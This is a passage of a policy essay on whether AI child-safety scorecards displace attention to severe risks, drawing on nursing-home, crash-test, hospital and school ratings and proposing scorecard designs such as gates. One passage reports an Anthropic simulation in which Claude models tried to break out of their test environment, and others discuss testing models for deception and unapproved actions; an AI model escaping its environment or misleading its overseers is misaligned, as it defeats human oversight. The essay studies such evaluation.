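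In Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, nonprofit nursing homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, improving where the government disclosed quality and slipping where it disclosed less. This is relevant to AI because some developers have charitable or public-benefit missions written into their legal structure, and a nonprofit mission didn't keep the nursing homes from favoring what was disclosed.

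Rachel Werner and colleagues got a more mixed result in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009), which studied patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. Homes that scored well on the published measures, or improved a lot on them, also improved care that the government didn't report. At low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same or got worse.

The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. A well-run home might respond to a report card by training its nurses better, which improves care generally, while a struggling home with few staff to spare might move them to the areas of care the government reports on. These responses correspond to shared work and moving hours in the example above. Some of the disagreement may also come from the two researchers looking at different aspects of care.

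If AI companies behave in the same way, the leading developers could respond to a child-safety rating while still working on severe risks, and weaker ones could let that work slip. That would be only mildly reassuring because, although the leading developers have the most dangerous models, several companies with failing grades for existential safety also release capable ones.

Researchers could check for a decline in unreported care because they had other data on the patients, but outsiders might be unable to detect a similar decline in work on severe risks.

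### The untested side of the car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organization that crash-tests and rates cars, introduced a test in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with only a quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Crashes like this are dangerous because they miss most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "Good" rating.

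In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) checked whether passengers had benefited too. They crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated "Good" on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
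| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Buyers couldn't have seen most of the differences. Even with the bumper covers removed, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked lopsided to engineers, but the Forester and the CX-5 also did noticeably worse on the passenger's side.

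This is good evidence that manufacturers improved what IIHS tested and often left the rest alone, but it doesn't show that passengers became less safe. Mueller and Nolan compared the driver's and passenger's sides of the same vehicles. They didn't compare the passenger's side before and after the driver's test began in 2012, so the SUVs may have protected passengers just as badly before then. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them fix more vehicles quickly, which is sensible because every car has a driver and many have no passenger.

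The engineers also crashed the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4 into a barrier that overlaps 40% of the front, and both cars would have earned a "Good" rating. IIHS explains that testers in countries that drive on the left run this test on what Americans call the passenger's side. A manufacturer selling the same car worldwide therefore has to protect both sides. Nobody else ran the narrower test, so it did not put the same pressure on manufacturers to protect the passenger's side.

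For AI, this suggests that a narrow scorecard does less harm when somebody else scores what it omits. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety already do some of this scoring, but their ratings will only have the effect that the foreign crash tests had if customers or governments act on them. Car makers responded once they had a reason to, and some had already fitted better passenger airbags by the time IIHS rated the passenger's side in 2017, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017).

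### Looking for the same effect at AI developers

There are no public figures on how AI companies divide their safety staff or computing time between chatbot harms and severe risks, so a study like Lu's isn't possible for AI yet. The only evidence is a handful of episodes, and it's hard to trace any of them to a scorecard.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, shows how hard it is to isolate a rating's effect on a developer. Common Sense Media judged AI companions to be an unacceptable risk for minors in April 2025, and six months later the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. The rating may have contributed, but bereaved families were also suing the company, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. Character.AI also mainly sells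 companionship, so it probably had little work on severe risks to displace.

OpenAI responded to its "Unacceptable Risk" rating in October 2026 by disputing the tests. If it later improves its replies to users in crisis, the lawsuits it faces over users' suicides will explain the change at least as well as the rating does.

If ratings strongly influenced developers, AI companies should have improved on what the Future of Life Institute grades. In July 2025 the institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and both got the same grades a year later. The best grade for existential safety rose from a D to a D+. The comparison is rough because the indicators and reviewers changed, and a company might have to improve a lot just to keep its grade. Few parents choose a chatbot by this index, so a consumer rating might influence developers more.

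The best-documented loss of severe-risk work at a developer had no obvious connection to ratings. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Severe-risk work competes with everything a company can sell, and improving a child-safety grade is probably one of the smaller competing demands.

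But chatbot harms and severe risks do sometimes compete for the same people's time. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness, the person in charge of planning for dangerous capabilities. His post mentioned both the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. Someone responsible for both problems could build tests and safeguards that serve both, or could spend most of their time on whichever was in the news. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work would suggest assigning the two problems to different people.

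### Whether a partial solution weakens support for regulation

Lawmakers respond to voters, campaigners and officials, so a scorecard could reduce regulation by persuading any of these groups that somebody has already dealt with the problem. Researchers have tested three versions of this idea, all on environmental policy. They involve companies that act voluntarily, people who have already taken some action themselves, and governments that can choose a painless policy over a costly one. A good safety rating resembles each of these in some way.

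In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They found that fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was greatest when every company in an industry took part. They conclude that companies can prevent stronger rules by adopting weak ones of their own.

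Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, looked for the effect using real companies and real proposals. Their two preregistered experiments had over 2,800 American participants. In the first, some people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before saying whether they supported a law giving refunds for returned bottles. The pledges made no clear difference to support for the law. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but didn't make the company more persuasive when it argued for or against the law.

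The researchers designed the second experiment to make opinions as easy to shift as possible. They chose insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which few people have firm views and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, along with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth and arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

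Two opposing reactions seem to explain why the change was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and those who thought so supported regulation less. But the readers also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the new rules, and those who believed this supported regulation more.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect across all participants. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop. These results cast serious doubt on the original finding for ordinary voters, but Kim and colleagues didn't test activists or officials, who have more influence over which bills reach a vote.

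### Doing one's bit, and choosing the easy policy

A parent who has carefully picked a well-rated chatbot might feel that the family has dealt with AI safety. Seth Werfel found something similar in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima disaster. *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (Stanford News, 2017) describes his surveys of about 12,000 people. Half of them ticked off the things they did to save energy at home, and they were about 13% less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

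A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect, so the effect apparently depended on people feeling that they had done a reasonable amount. The longer checklist also led people to rate individual action as more important than government action. Werfel cautioned against applying the result to committed campaigners.

Most later studies haven't found the same effect. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, concluded that focusing on personal green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Three American surveys with nearly 6,000 people in total, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, also tested Werfel's explanation. Reminding people of what they had already done made them feel that they had done enough, as the explanation requires, but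 it didn't make them less willing to act together with others. It left support for a carbon tax on individuals unchanged and raised support for one on companies.

The effect did appear in a New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that information about the importance of individual action reduced their support for climate policy in farming. These owners might bear some of the cost of such a policy. Most voters wouldn't expect to pay much for rules on testing AI models, so the result may apply more to AI companies' employees and investors than to parents.

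The third version of the idea is perhaps closest to what a legislature faces. In six experiments published in 2019, people considered a carbon tax either by itself or alongside a "nudge" that would sign households up to renewable energy unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both.

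The results of the later experiments are useful for thinking about AI:

- The green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44%. The easy policy weakened the hard one only when both addressed the same problem.
- Among graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a job that influenced policy, support fell from 76% to 59% when they considered the nudge first. Expertise didn't protect them.
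- When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% without the explanation. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

If this carries over, a good child-safety rating or a chatbot law could weaken support for frontier rules, but only among people who think of "AI safety" as a single problem rather than two separate ones. Stating what the smaller measure doesn't do might prevent this loss of support without harming the measure itself.

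People made these hypothetical choices within minutes of reading about both policies. Legislators have months to decide, and lobbyists on every side remind them what a bill leaves out. The three groups of studies suggest that partial solutions can weaken support for regulation, especially when someone presents the easy measure as an answer to the same problem, but that the average effect on the public is small.

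### Counting bills in 2026

American lawmakers certainly gave chatbots plenty of attention in 2026. State legislators put forward about 100 chatbot bills, and governors signed 16 of them.

There is much less legislation on severe risks. The best-known state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Congress, three major proposals on frontier AI were pending at the start of December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

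- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

The count of about a hundred chatbot bills and a handful of frontier bills doesn't prove that children's safety has pushed out other issues, because it doesn't include what lawmakers would have done without the chatbot bills. Suppose they would have written five frontier bills anyway, and they wrote five in 2026. The ratio would be 20 to 1 even though no frontier bills had been displaced.

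The imbalance also has ordinary causes. States often copy each other's bills, so one idea about chatbots can produce dozens of them. Frontier laws need less copying because a single large state can set rules for developers that sell everywhere, and most of the leading developers are based in California. A chatbot bill is also easier for a part-time legislator to write and explain than a bill on testing for biological weapons. Bills also vary enormously in strength, and Schiff's proposal alone could change what developers do about severe risks more than 16 chatbot laws change what they do about teenagers.

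Individual lawmakers' records don't fit the idea of displacement well. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing, including for loss of control. A month later they introduced another to keep AI companions away from minors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which addresses severe risks, that September and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. The day he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter child-safety bill that Common Sense Media had backed.

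These lawmakers could still have achieved more on severe risks if they had worked on nothing else. A better test would use events that draw lawmakers' attention to chatbots in some states but not others. If a teenager's death led to heavy local coverage of chatbots in one state, researchers could check whether its legislature then dropped or delayed frontier bills more often than legislatures in similar states. They would need committee calendars and hearing records as well as bill counts, which can include bills that never get a hearing.

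### Child safety in the fight over state laws

Campaigners and companies do use child safety in arguments about wider AI rules, and it has helped both sides.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. A compromise in the Senate shortened the ban to five years and exempted child-safety laws that didn't burden AI companies too heavily. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise, withdrew her support because she thought it would still leave children unprotected. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Other objections also mattered, especially those of governors who didn't want to lose their powers. The ban would have threatened laws on severe risks too, and California passed one, SB 53, within three months of the vote. Concern about children therefore helped to protect frontier regulation, much as Bruce Reed says Common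 Sense Media did when it supported SB 53.

Opponents of state AI laws have adapted by accommodating concerns about child safety. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws but leaving child-safety protections alone. Someone who fears crowding out would see this as a clear example, because the exception addresses the most popular objection to overriding state laws while leaving SB 53 and the RAISE Act open to being overridden. Meta had made a similar pairing a few months earlier, when it set up a political fund to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry and, among other aims, to put parents in charge of how their children use AI.

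The administration's defenders can reasonably reply that the two kinds of law are different. States have always protected children, whereas fifty sets of rules for training the same AI model could be a burden. Someone could believe this without wanting to use children as cover. They could also want strict rules on severe risks but think the federal government should write them, not the states.

None of this shows that a scorecard changed a vote. The exception for child safety also did not stop New York Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later the same month.

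## Scorecard designs that keep severe risks in view

In the carbon-tax experiments, people kept supporting the tax when they learned how little the easier policy would achieve. A rater might similarly keep severe risks in view by changing a scorecard's name, layout or scoring, sometimes without running new tests.

The table compares six designs. Premise 1 is that consumer scorecards omit severe risks, premise 3 is that people treat a partial score as an overall verdict, and premise 4 is that this takes attention or work away from severe risks.

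| Design | Premise it addresses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A name that states the scope | 3 | European car ratings, which list the versions they cover |
| Visible "not assessed" rows | 3 | US hospital grades |
| Separate grades with no overall grade | 3 | School report cards in England |
| A gate on the overall grade | 3 and 4, and 1 if the rater tests for severe risks | European car ratings, US hospital stars |
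| A company's severe-risk grades beside the product rating | 1 | No close one |
| A rule against overstating a partial result | 3 | EU law on environmental claims |

No scorecard design addresses premise 2, because changing the layout can't make a score for replies to users in crisis a better guide to weapons risks. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from ratings of cars, hospitals and schools, though AI raters already use gates and separate grades.

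### Putting the scope in the name

Common Sense Media's page on ChatGPT for Teens has the heading "AI risk assessment", with "Overall risk" and "Unacceptable Risk" below it. According to the text, the rating concerns under-18s, but someone who sees only the label won't learn which risks the testers looked for. The label "Child-safety risk: Unacceptable" would be more specific and take up about the same space.

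A good name would also identify the version and the date. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests and rates new cars in Europe, tells buyers which variants of a model a rating covers, according to its *Application of Star Rating* (2025). Its ratings expire after the current three-year rating period and two more. AI ratings need to expire much sooner, since the Youth AI Safety Institute says a full assessment can take weeks and the product may look different by the time the assessment comes out. A label for the institute's latest assessment could be "Child-safety rating, ChatGPT teen accounts, tested July to September 2026".

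People will shorten a scorecard name that states its scope, both in conversation and in headlines. Readers can also learn from the full name what the rater tested, but not what the rater left out. I know of no experiment on whether a narrower name changes what people infer, so this design is only plausible, but it would take almost no effort to adopt.

### Showing what the rater didn't test

A rater could add three rows to a child-safety card, in concrete language:

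- Could it take serious actions nobody approved? **Not tested.**
- Could it mislead the people who check it? **Not tested.**
- Could it help someone make a weapon? **Not tested.**

Listing untested risks as blank rows has the best experimental support, since students rated a car much lower when a list named the features they hadn't read about. But a blank row is ambiguous. The rater may have chosen not to test, the company may have refused to cooperate, or nobody may know how to run the test. A parent should draw a different conclusion in each case, so the card needs a different label for each.

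American hospital ratings show how much trouble missing data can cause. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, grades hospitals from A to F, partly using a voluntary survey. It gave hospitals that skipped the survey substitute scores, and Healthcare Dive quotes a judge's finding that a 2024 change made it "almost impossible" for them to pass. Five Florida hospitals sued, and in March 2026 the judge ruled that the method had no scientific basis and broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026).

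In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026), Binder called the decision "a threat to patient safety" and said the trial had focused on one nuance of the method that probably hadn't changed the hospitals' overall grades. The judge denied Leapfrog's appeal in June (WUSF, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, 2026). According to Paige Twenter, Leapfrog now leaves about 450 nonparticipating hospitals ungraded and marks each with a red "Declined to Respond" notice.

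The notice is more accurate than an F, but a hospital that expects a D can now avoid that grade by not responding. AI companies could do the same. xAI didn't answer the latest survey for the Future of Life Institute's index, although it had answered the earlier ones. The institute still grades companies that don't reply, and it counts replying as one of its 37 indicators, so not replying lowers a company's score slightly but doesn't automatically fail it.

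Developer boycotts are a bigger problem for severe-risk ratings than for child-safety ratings, because a rater can test a public app without the developer's help but needs that help to test an unreleased model.

Reuel and colleagues have already automated part of this design. Their tool flags details missing from published AI test results and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. It is useful even when an evaluator hasn't filled in every field. However, it looks for gaps in how a test was reported, and would need an agreed list of risks before it could flag a test that nobody ran.

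### Separate grades with no overall grade

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, used to give each school one overall grade, and a serious failure in safeguarding could lower that grade. In 2022 its inspectors gave Caversham Primary School in Reading the lowest overall grade because of safeguarding, although they rated its teaching and pupils' behaviour "Good". The head teacher, Ruth Perry, killed herself before the report came out, and a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

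The government dropped Ofsted's single grade in September 2024 because one-word judgements weren't working for parents or schools, according to Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024). Ofsted now grades areas such as achievement, inclusion and attendance separately on a five-point scale, and marks safeguarding as "met" or "not met".

Irwin Mitchell's *Understanding Ofsted’s reforms* cites a YouGov poll in which two-thirds of parents preferred Ofsted's proposed report cards to one-word judgements. That preference doesn't show that parents understand the cards, and the University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards* describes the response to the pilot versions as mixed.

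Parents see separate grades, but Ofsted also kept a rule for deciding which schools need urgent attention. Tes reports that a school goes into special measures if it fails on safeguarding and gets the lowest grade in at least one other area. It then faces up to six inspections within 24 months. AI raters could likewise publish separate grades while regulators use a similar rule to decide what needs urgent attention.

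Separate grades help with premise 3 only if severe risks are among them. Common Sense Media publishes eight separate ratings, and a parent could read all eight without learning that nobody tested for weapons. A company could also advertise its best grade and ignore the rest. Many readers want one answer, so if the rater won't combine the grades, a newspaper may, probably by averaging them.

### How gates work for cars and hospitals

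Unlike an average, a gate limits the overall grade when one chosen item falls below a threshold, whatever the other items show.

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores cars out of 100 in each of four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. In the full scheme, a car needs at least 80 in every area for five stars, 70 for four, and so on down to 40 for one. A car with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 62 would therefore get three stars, even though its average is almost 87.

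The five-star threshold for safe driving rises from 60 in 2026 to 70 in 2027 and 80 from 2028, which gives manufacturers some time to adjust. Euro NCAP also lets a car transfer up to five spare points between neighbouring areas, mainly to stop tiny differences in test results from changing its star rating.

However, Autotouring (2026), a Luxembourg motoring magazine, found that the gates can still let good results offset poor ones. The BMW iX3 got five stars and 86% for crash protection, despite scoring only 17% for protecting a pedestrian's pelvis and 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists overall. Protection of pedestrians and cyclists counts for only a fifth of the crash-protection score, so good protection for the people inside the car made up for the low results.

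Before 2026, pedestrians and cyclists had their own category with its own minimum, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. If that category still existed and used the full scheme's thresholds, the iX3's 64% would limit the car to three stars.

An AI rater could make the same mistake by putting autonomy, deception and misuse uplift into one "severe risk" category and setting a minimum only for the total. Each severe risk needs its own minimum, because a model can score well overall and badly on one of them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model with the best overall frontier-risk score came joint last on manipulation.

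American hospital ratings show that a scorecard can hide poor safety if its minimum safety requirement is too weak. The federal government gives hospitals one to five stars based on five groups of measures, including deaths, readmissions and safety of care. Some hospitals were getting five stars despite being in the worst quarter for safety. Hospitals in that quarter can now get no more than four, according to *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

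The cap took a star from only 15 of the 3,203 hospitals rated in 2026. From 2027, CMS will instead take one star from any hospital with two or more stars that ranks in the worst quarter. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that, on 2024 data, the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 hospitals and the one-star cut those of 459.

CMS doesn't plan to mark the capped hospitals on its public website, so patients can't tell a hospital that is good at everything from one that is otherwise excellent but has poor safety. The cap also applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, which excludes about a quarter of rated hospitals. If AI raters copied that exemption, a developer could avoid a misuse gate by never running an uplift trial.

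Treating missing results as failures would close this loophole, but Leapfrog ended up in court for something similar. A rater could instead withhold the top grade until the evidence exists. A company with no uplift trial might then get a B at best, which is easier to defend than an F because it doesn't imply that anyone found a danger.

CMS's gate is also relative, so a quarter of hospitals will always be in the worst quarter, however safe they all become. With AI, the opposite problem is more worrying, because most developers would pass a relative gate even if all of them were dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids this, but someone has to decide where to set it.

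### Applying Red Lines to severe risks

The Youth AI Safety Institute already uses its five Red Lines for severe harms to children as fixed gates. Its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens applied a 95% threshold to each. When a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT had to offer one at least 95% of the time.

ChatGPT missed the threshold on suicide and self-harm, delusional beliefs, and disordered eating. It offered a resource in 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm and 83% on eating disorders. One miss is enough to make the rating for keeping children safe "Unacceptable", so ChatGPT received that rating even though it firmly refused romantic and sexual roleplay. The overall rating still involves some judgement, and Common Sense Media may change the thresholds from one test plan to another.

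The thresholds are high because a missed crisis can be fatal. But they apply only to missed crises, not false alarms, so a chatbot could pass by adding a hotline number to every reply. Teenagers would probably stop noticing the number.

Nothing in the rule limits it to children. A rater could set a Red Line for each severe risk:

- **Autonomy:** the AI stays within its instructions in at least 95% of test runs.
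- **Deception:** it describes its work truthfully in at least 95% of them.
- **Misuse uplift:** it gives no useful help in at least 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards.

Missing any of them would make the overall rating "Unacceptable". The misuse test would measure only safeguards until someone ran a trial with volunteers to measure uplift.

As a rough guide, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on misuse and Gemini 4 Neon would narrowly fail, based on Gray Swan's existing figures for biological weapons.

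On autonomy, the answer depends on the test, and the choice of test can matter more than the choice of threshold. If a rater used the Anthropic simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tried to break out of their test environment in most runs, Claude's rating would drop from "Moderate" to "Unacceptable". But the same models might well pass a test of tasks they could finish without crossing a boundary.

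For weapons, 95% is too low because an attacker, unlike a teenager in crisis, will keep trying until an attempt succeeds. To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000. A rater would need around 6,000 attempts with no successes to be fairly confident of that.

Developers could help raters by stating how much risk they consider acceptable, but they have mostly provided little usable information. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the basic inputs to risk management are underdeveloped across the industry. For now, raters would have to choose the thresholds themselves and defend them.

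### What a gate would do to company grades

The Future of Life Institute's index already includes a severe-risk domain, existential safety, but averages it with five others. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, with a plus or minus moving a grade by about 0.3. Anthropic's six grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, where 1.3 is the D+ for existential safety. There are several ways to combine them:

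- The plain average of all six is 2.55, which is a C+.
- The average without existential safety is 2.80, which is a B-.
- With the overall grade capped at the existential-safety grade, it is 1.3, which is a D+.

The author calculated these figures from the published letter grades, and they are not the institute's own results. The institute's published score for Anthropic is 2.66, probably because it averages more exact scores and then rounds down to letter grades.

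Leaving out existential safety raises Anthropic's average by only a quarter of a point. So a rater who adds one severe-risk item to an average technically addresses premise 1, but readers may barely notice the difference.

The next table repeats the calculation for every company. The last column shows the results under a looser gate, where the overall grade can be up to one full letter above the existential-safety grade.

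| Company | Plain average | Capped at existential safety | Capped one letter above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.3 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.0 | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The strict cap gives six of the nine companies an F, so the overall grade no longer distinguishes Meta, which has published a safety framework, from Mistral, which hasn't. The looser cap keeps the differences between companies but changes only two scores, one of them, Meta's, only slightly.

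The strict cap's one big advantage is that it gives developers who care about their grades a reason to work on severe risks first, which is how a gate might help with premise 4. Suppose Anthropic could raise either its information-sharing grade from B+ to A or its existential-safety grade from D+ to C. Each improvement adds 0.7 points in one domain, so each raises the plain average by about 0.12. Under the strict cap, only the existential-safety improvement raises the overall grade, and it does so by the full 0.7 points.

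That works only if developers think they can pass. A company with an F for existential safety gets no credit for improving anything else, and it might stop trying to score well on the index. Thresholds that rise on a schedule, like Euro NCAP's, would give it a reachable target.

Euro NCAP also handles the loss of detail well. It calculates a weighted average alongside the stars but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year. An AI rater could likewise publish the capped grade and use the average to rank companies with the same grade.

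### Severe-risk grades beside the product rating

A child-safety rater doesn't have to test for severe risks to mention them. It could print a company's grades from another rater next to its own rating of the product. With the scope in the name and the untested risks listed, a card for Claude might look like this:

| Claude app | Result |
|---|---|
| Child-safety risk (Common Sense Media, March 2026) | Moderate |
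| Could it take serious actions nobody approved? | Not tested |
| Could it mislead the people who check it? | Not tested |
| Could it help someone make a weapon? | Not tested |
| Anthropic's preparation for extreme risks (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | D+, joint best of nine companies |

This saves parents from finding and combining two ratings, and it takes little extra work because the results already exist. But none of the family scorecards compared above has such a panel, so there is no evidence on how parents would read one.

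Parents could easily misread the last row. The D+ applies to the company's plans, not the app, and a parent can't get a better grade by switching to a rival. Many children's apps also run on another company's model. For those apps, the panel would have to cover the model's developer, which the parent may never have heard of.

A child-safety rater that uses another organisation's grades also adopts the judgements behind them. For example, one of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Someone can take severe risks seriously and still oppose the ban, so the rater might prefer to draw on several sources.

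### Rules on what companies can claim

Even a careful scorecard won't help if the company's advert quotes only "rated low risk". EU Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, similarly bans companies from making an environmental claim about a whole product or business when it is true of only one part. One example in the directive is a product marketed as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled.

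The EU lists the banned practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a particular advert was likely to change a typical customer's decision. It would have to show this under the EU's general rules on misleading adverts.

The directive doesn't cover AI safety, but a similar rule could forbid adverts from saying only "rated low risk" when the rating covered just child safety. Without a law, a rater could partly achieve this by licensing its name and logo only for adverts that state the rating's scope.

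In Lyon and Maxwell's model, penalties for partial disclosure make some companies say nothing. That would matter less here, because independent raters publish their results whether or not companies advertise them. The bigger limitation is that a rule on adverts doesn't help a parent who misreads the scorecard itself. The EU ban has also applied for only about ten weeks, too short a time to show whether it works.

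### Crowded cards, false precision and funding

A card with too many rows may be worse than a simple one if parents stop reading it. Bruce Reed's point that parents want a straight answer is a fair objection to most of these designs. Three untested rows seem manageable, but 26 would not be, and people worried about jobs, privacy or the climate will want rows too. One defensible limit is to list only risks that could cause harm on a very large scale. A rater could run a fairly cheap experiment to find out how many rows parents will read.

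Gates can also make small differences look important. Suppose a chatbot correctly handles 97% of crisis messages in each of five categories, and a rater tests it with 100 independent prompts per category. The chatbot has about an 8% chance of scoring below 95% in a given category, and about a one-in-three chance of scoring below 95% in at least one of the five. A good product could therefore fail and then pass a retest without having changed.

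Human scoring adds more uncertainty, and the Youth AI Safety Institute didn't measure how well its scorers agreed in the ChatGPT assessment. ChatGPT missed the threshold by 7 points on suicide and self-harm and 12 on eating disorders, so modest disagreements probably wouldn't have changed its rating. When a score is closer to the threshold, a rater could require a clear margin or test again before announcing a failure.

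The Future of Life Institute's scores have a similar problem. The institute gives Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, but averaging its published letter grades reverses their order, so it makes sense to treat the two companies as tied.

Conflicts of interest from funding are harder to fix with a better layout. Anthropic helps fund the Youth AI Safety Institute and has the highest overall grade in the company index. If the institute added a panel with those grades, it would give one of its funders good publicity, even if it had sound reasons for adding them. Publishing thresholds before testing would help, because a rater couldn't then quietly relax the standard for a funder. Letting an outside group choose which severe-risk results appear on the card would also help.

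### Which designs to try first

Naming the untested risks is the best-supported change, although the evidence comes from students judging cars and might not carry over to parents judging chatbots. The change is also easy to make and to reverse, so I think child-safety raters should now add rows for those risks and state the scorecard's scope in its name.

Gates have a longer record in practice. Car and hospital raters have used them, and depending on the details, a gate can change 15 ratings or hundreds. These precedents don't show whether gates make products safer than averages do. Crash tests show that manufacturers respond to what raters test, but not that they needed a gate to do so. For severe risks, I would start with gates for autonomy and deception, where raters can test the model directly, and add one for misuse uplift when there are enough trials to support a threshold.

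The case for dropping the overall grade is weaker. England has tried it nationally, but the polling covers parents' preferences, not what they conclude from the cards. Company panels and advertising rules are reasonable ideas but have no results yet. The experiment on parents proposed earlier could test the company panel by adding a fifth group, which would require about 1,600 more participants.
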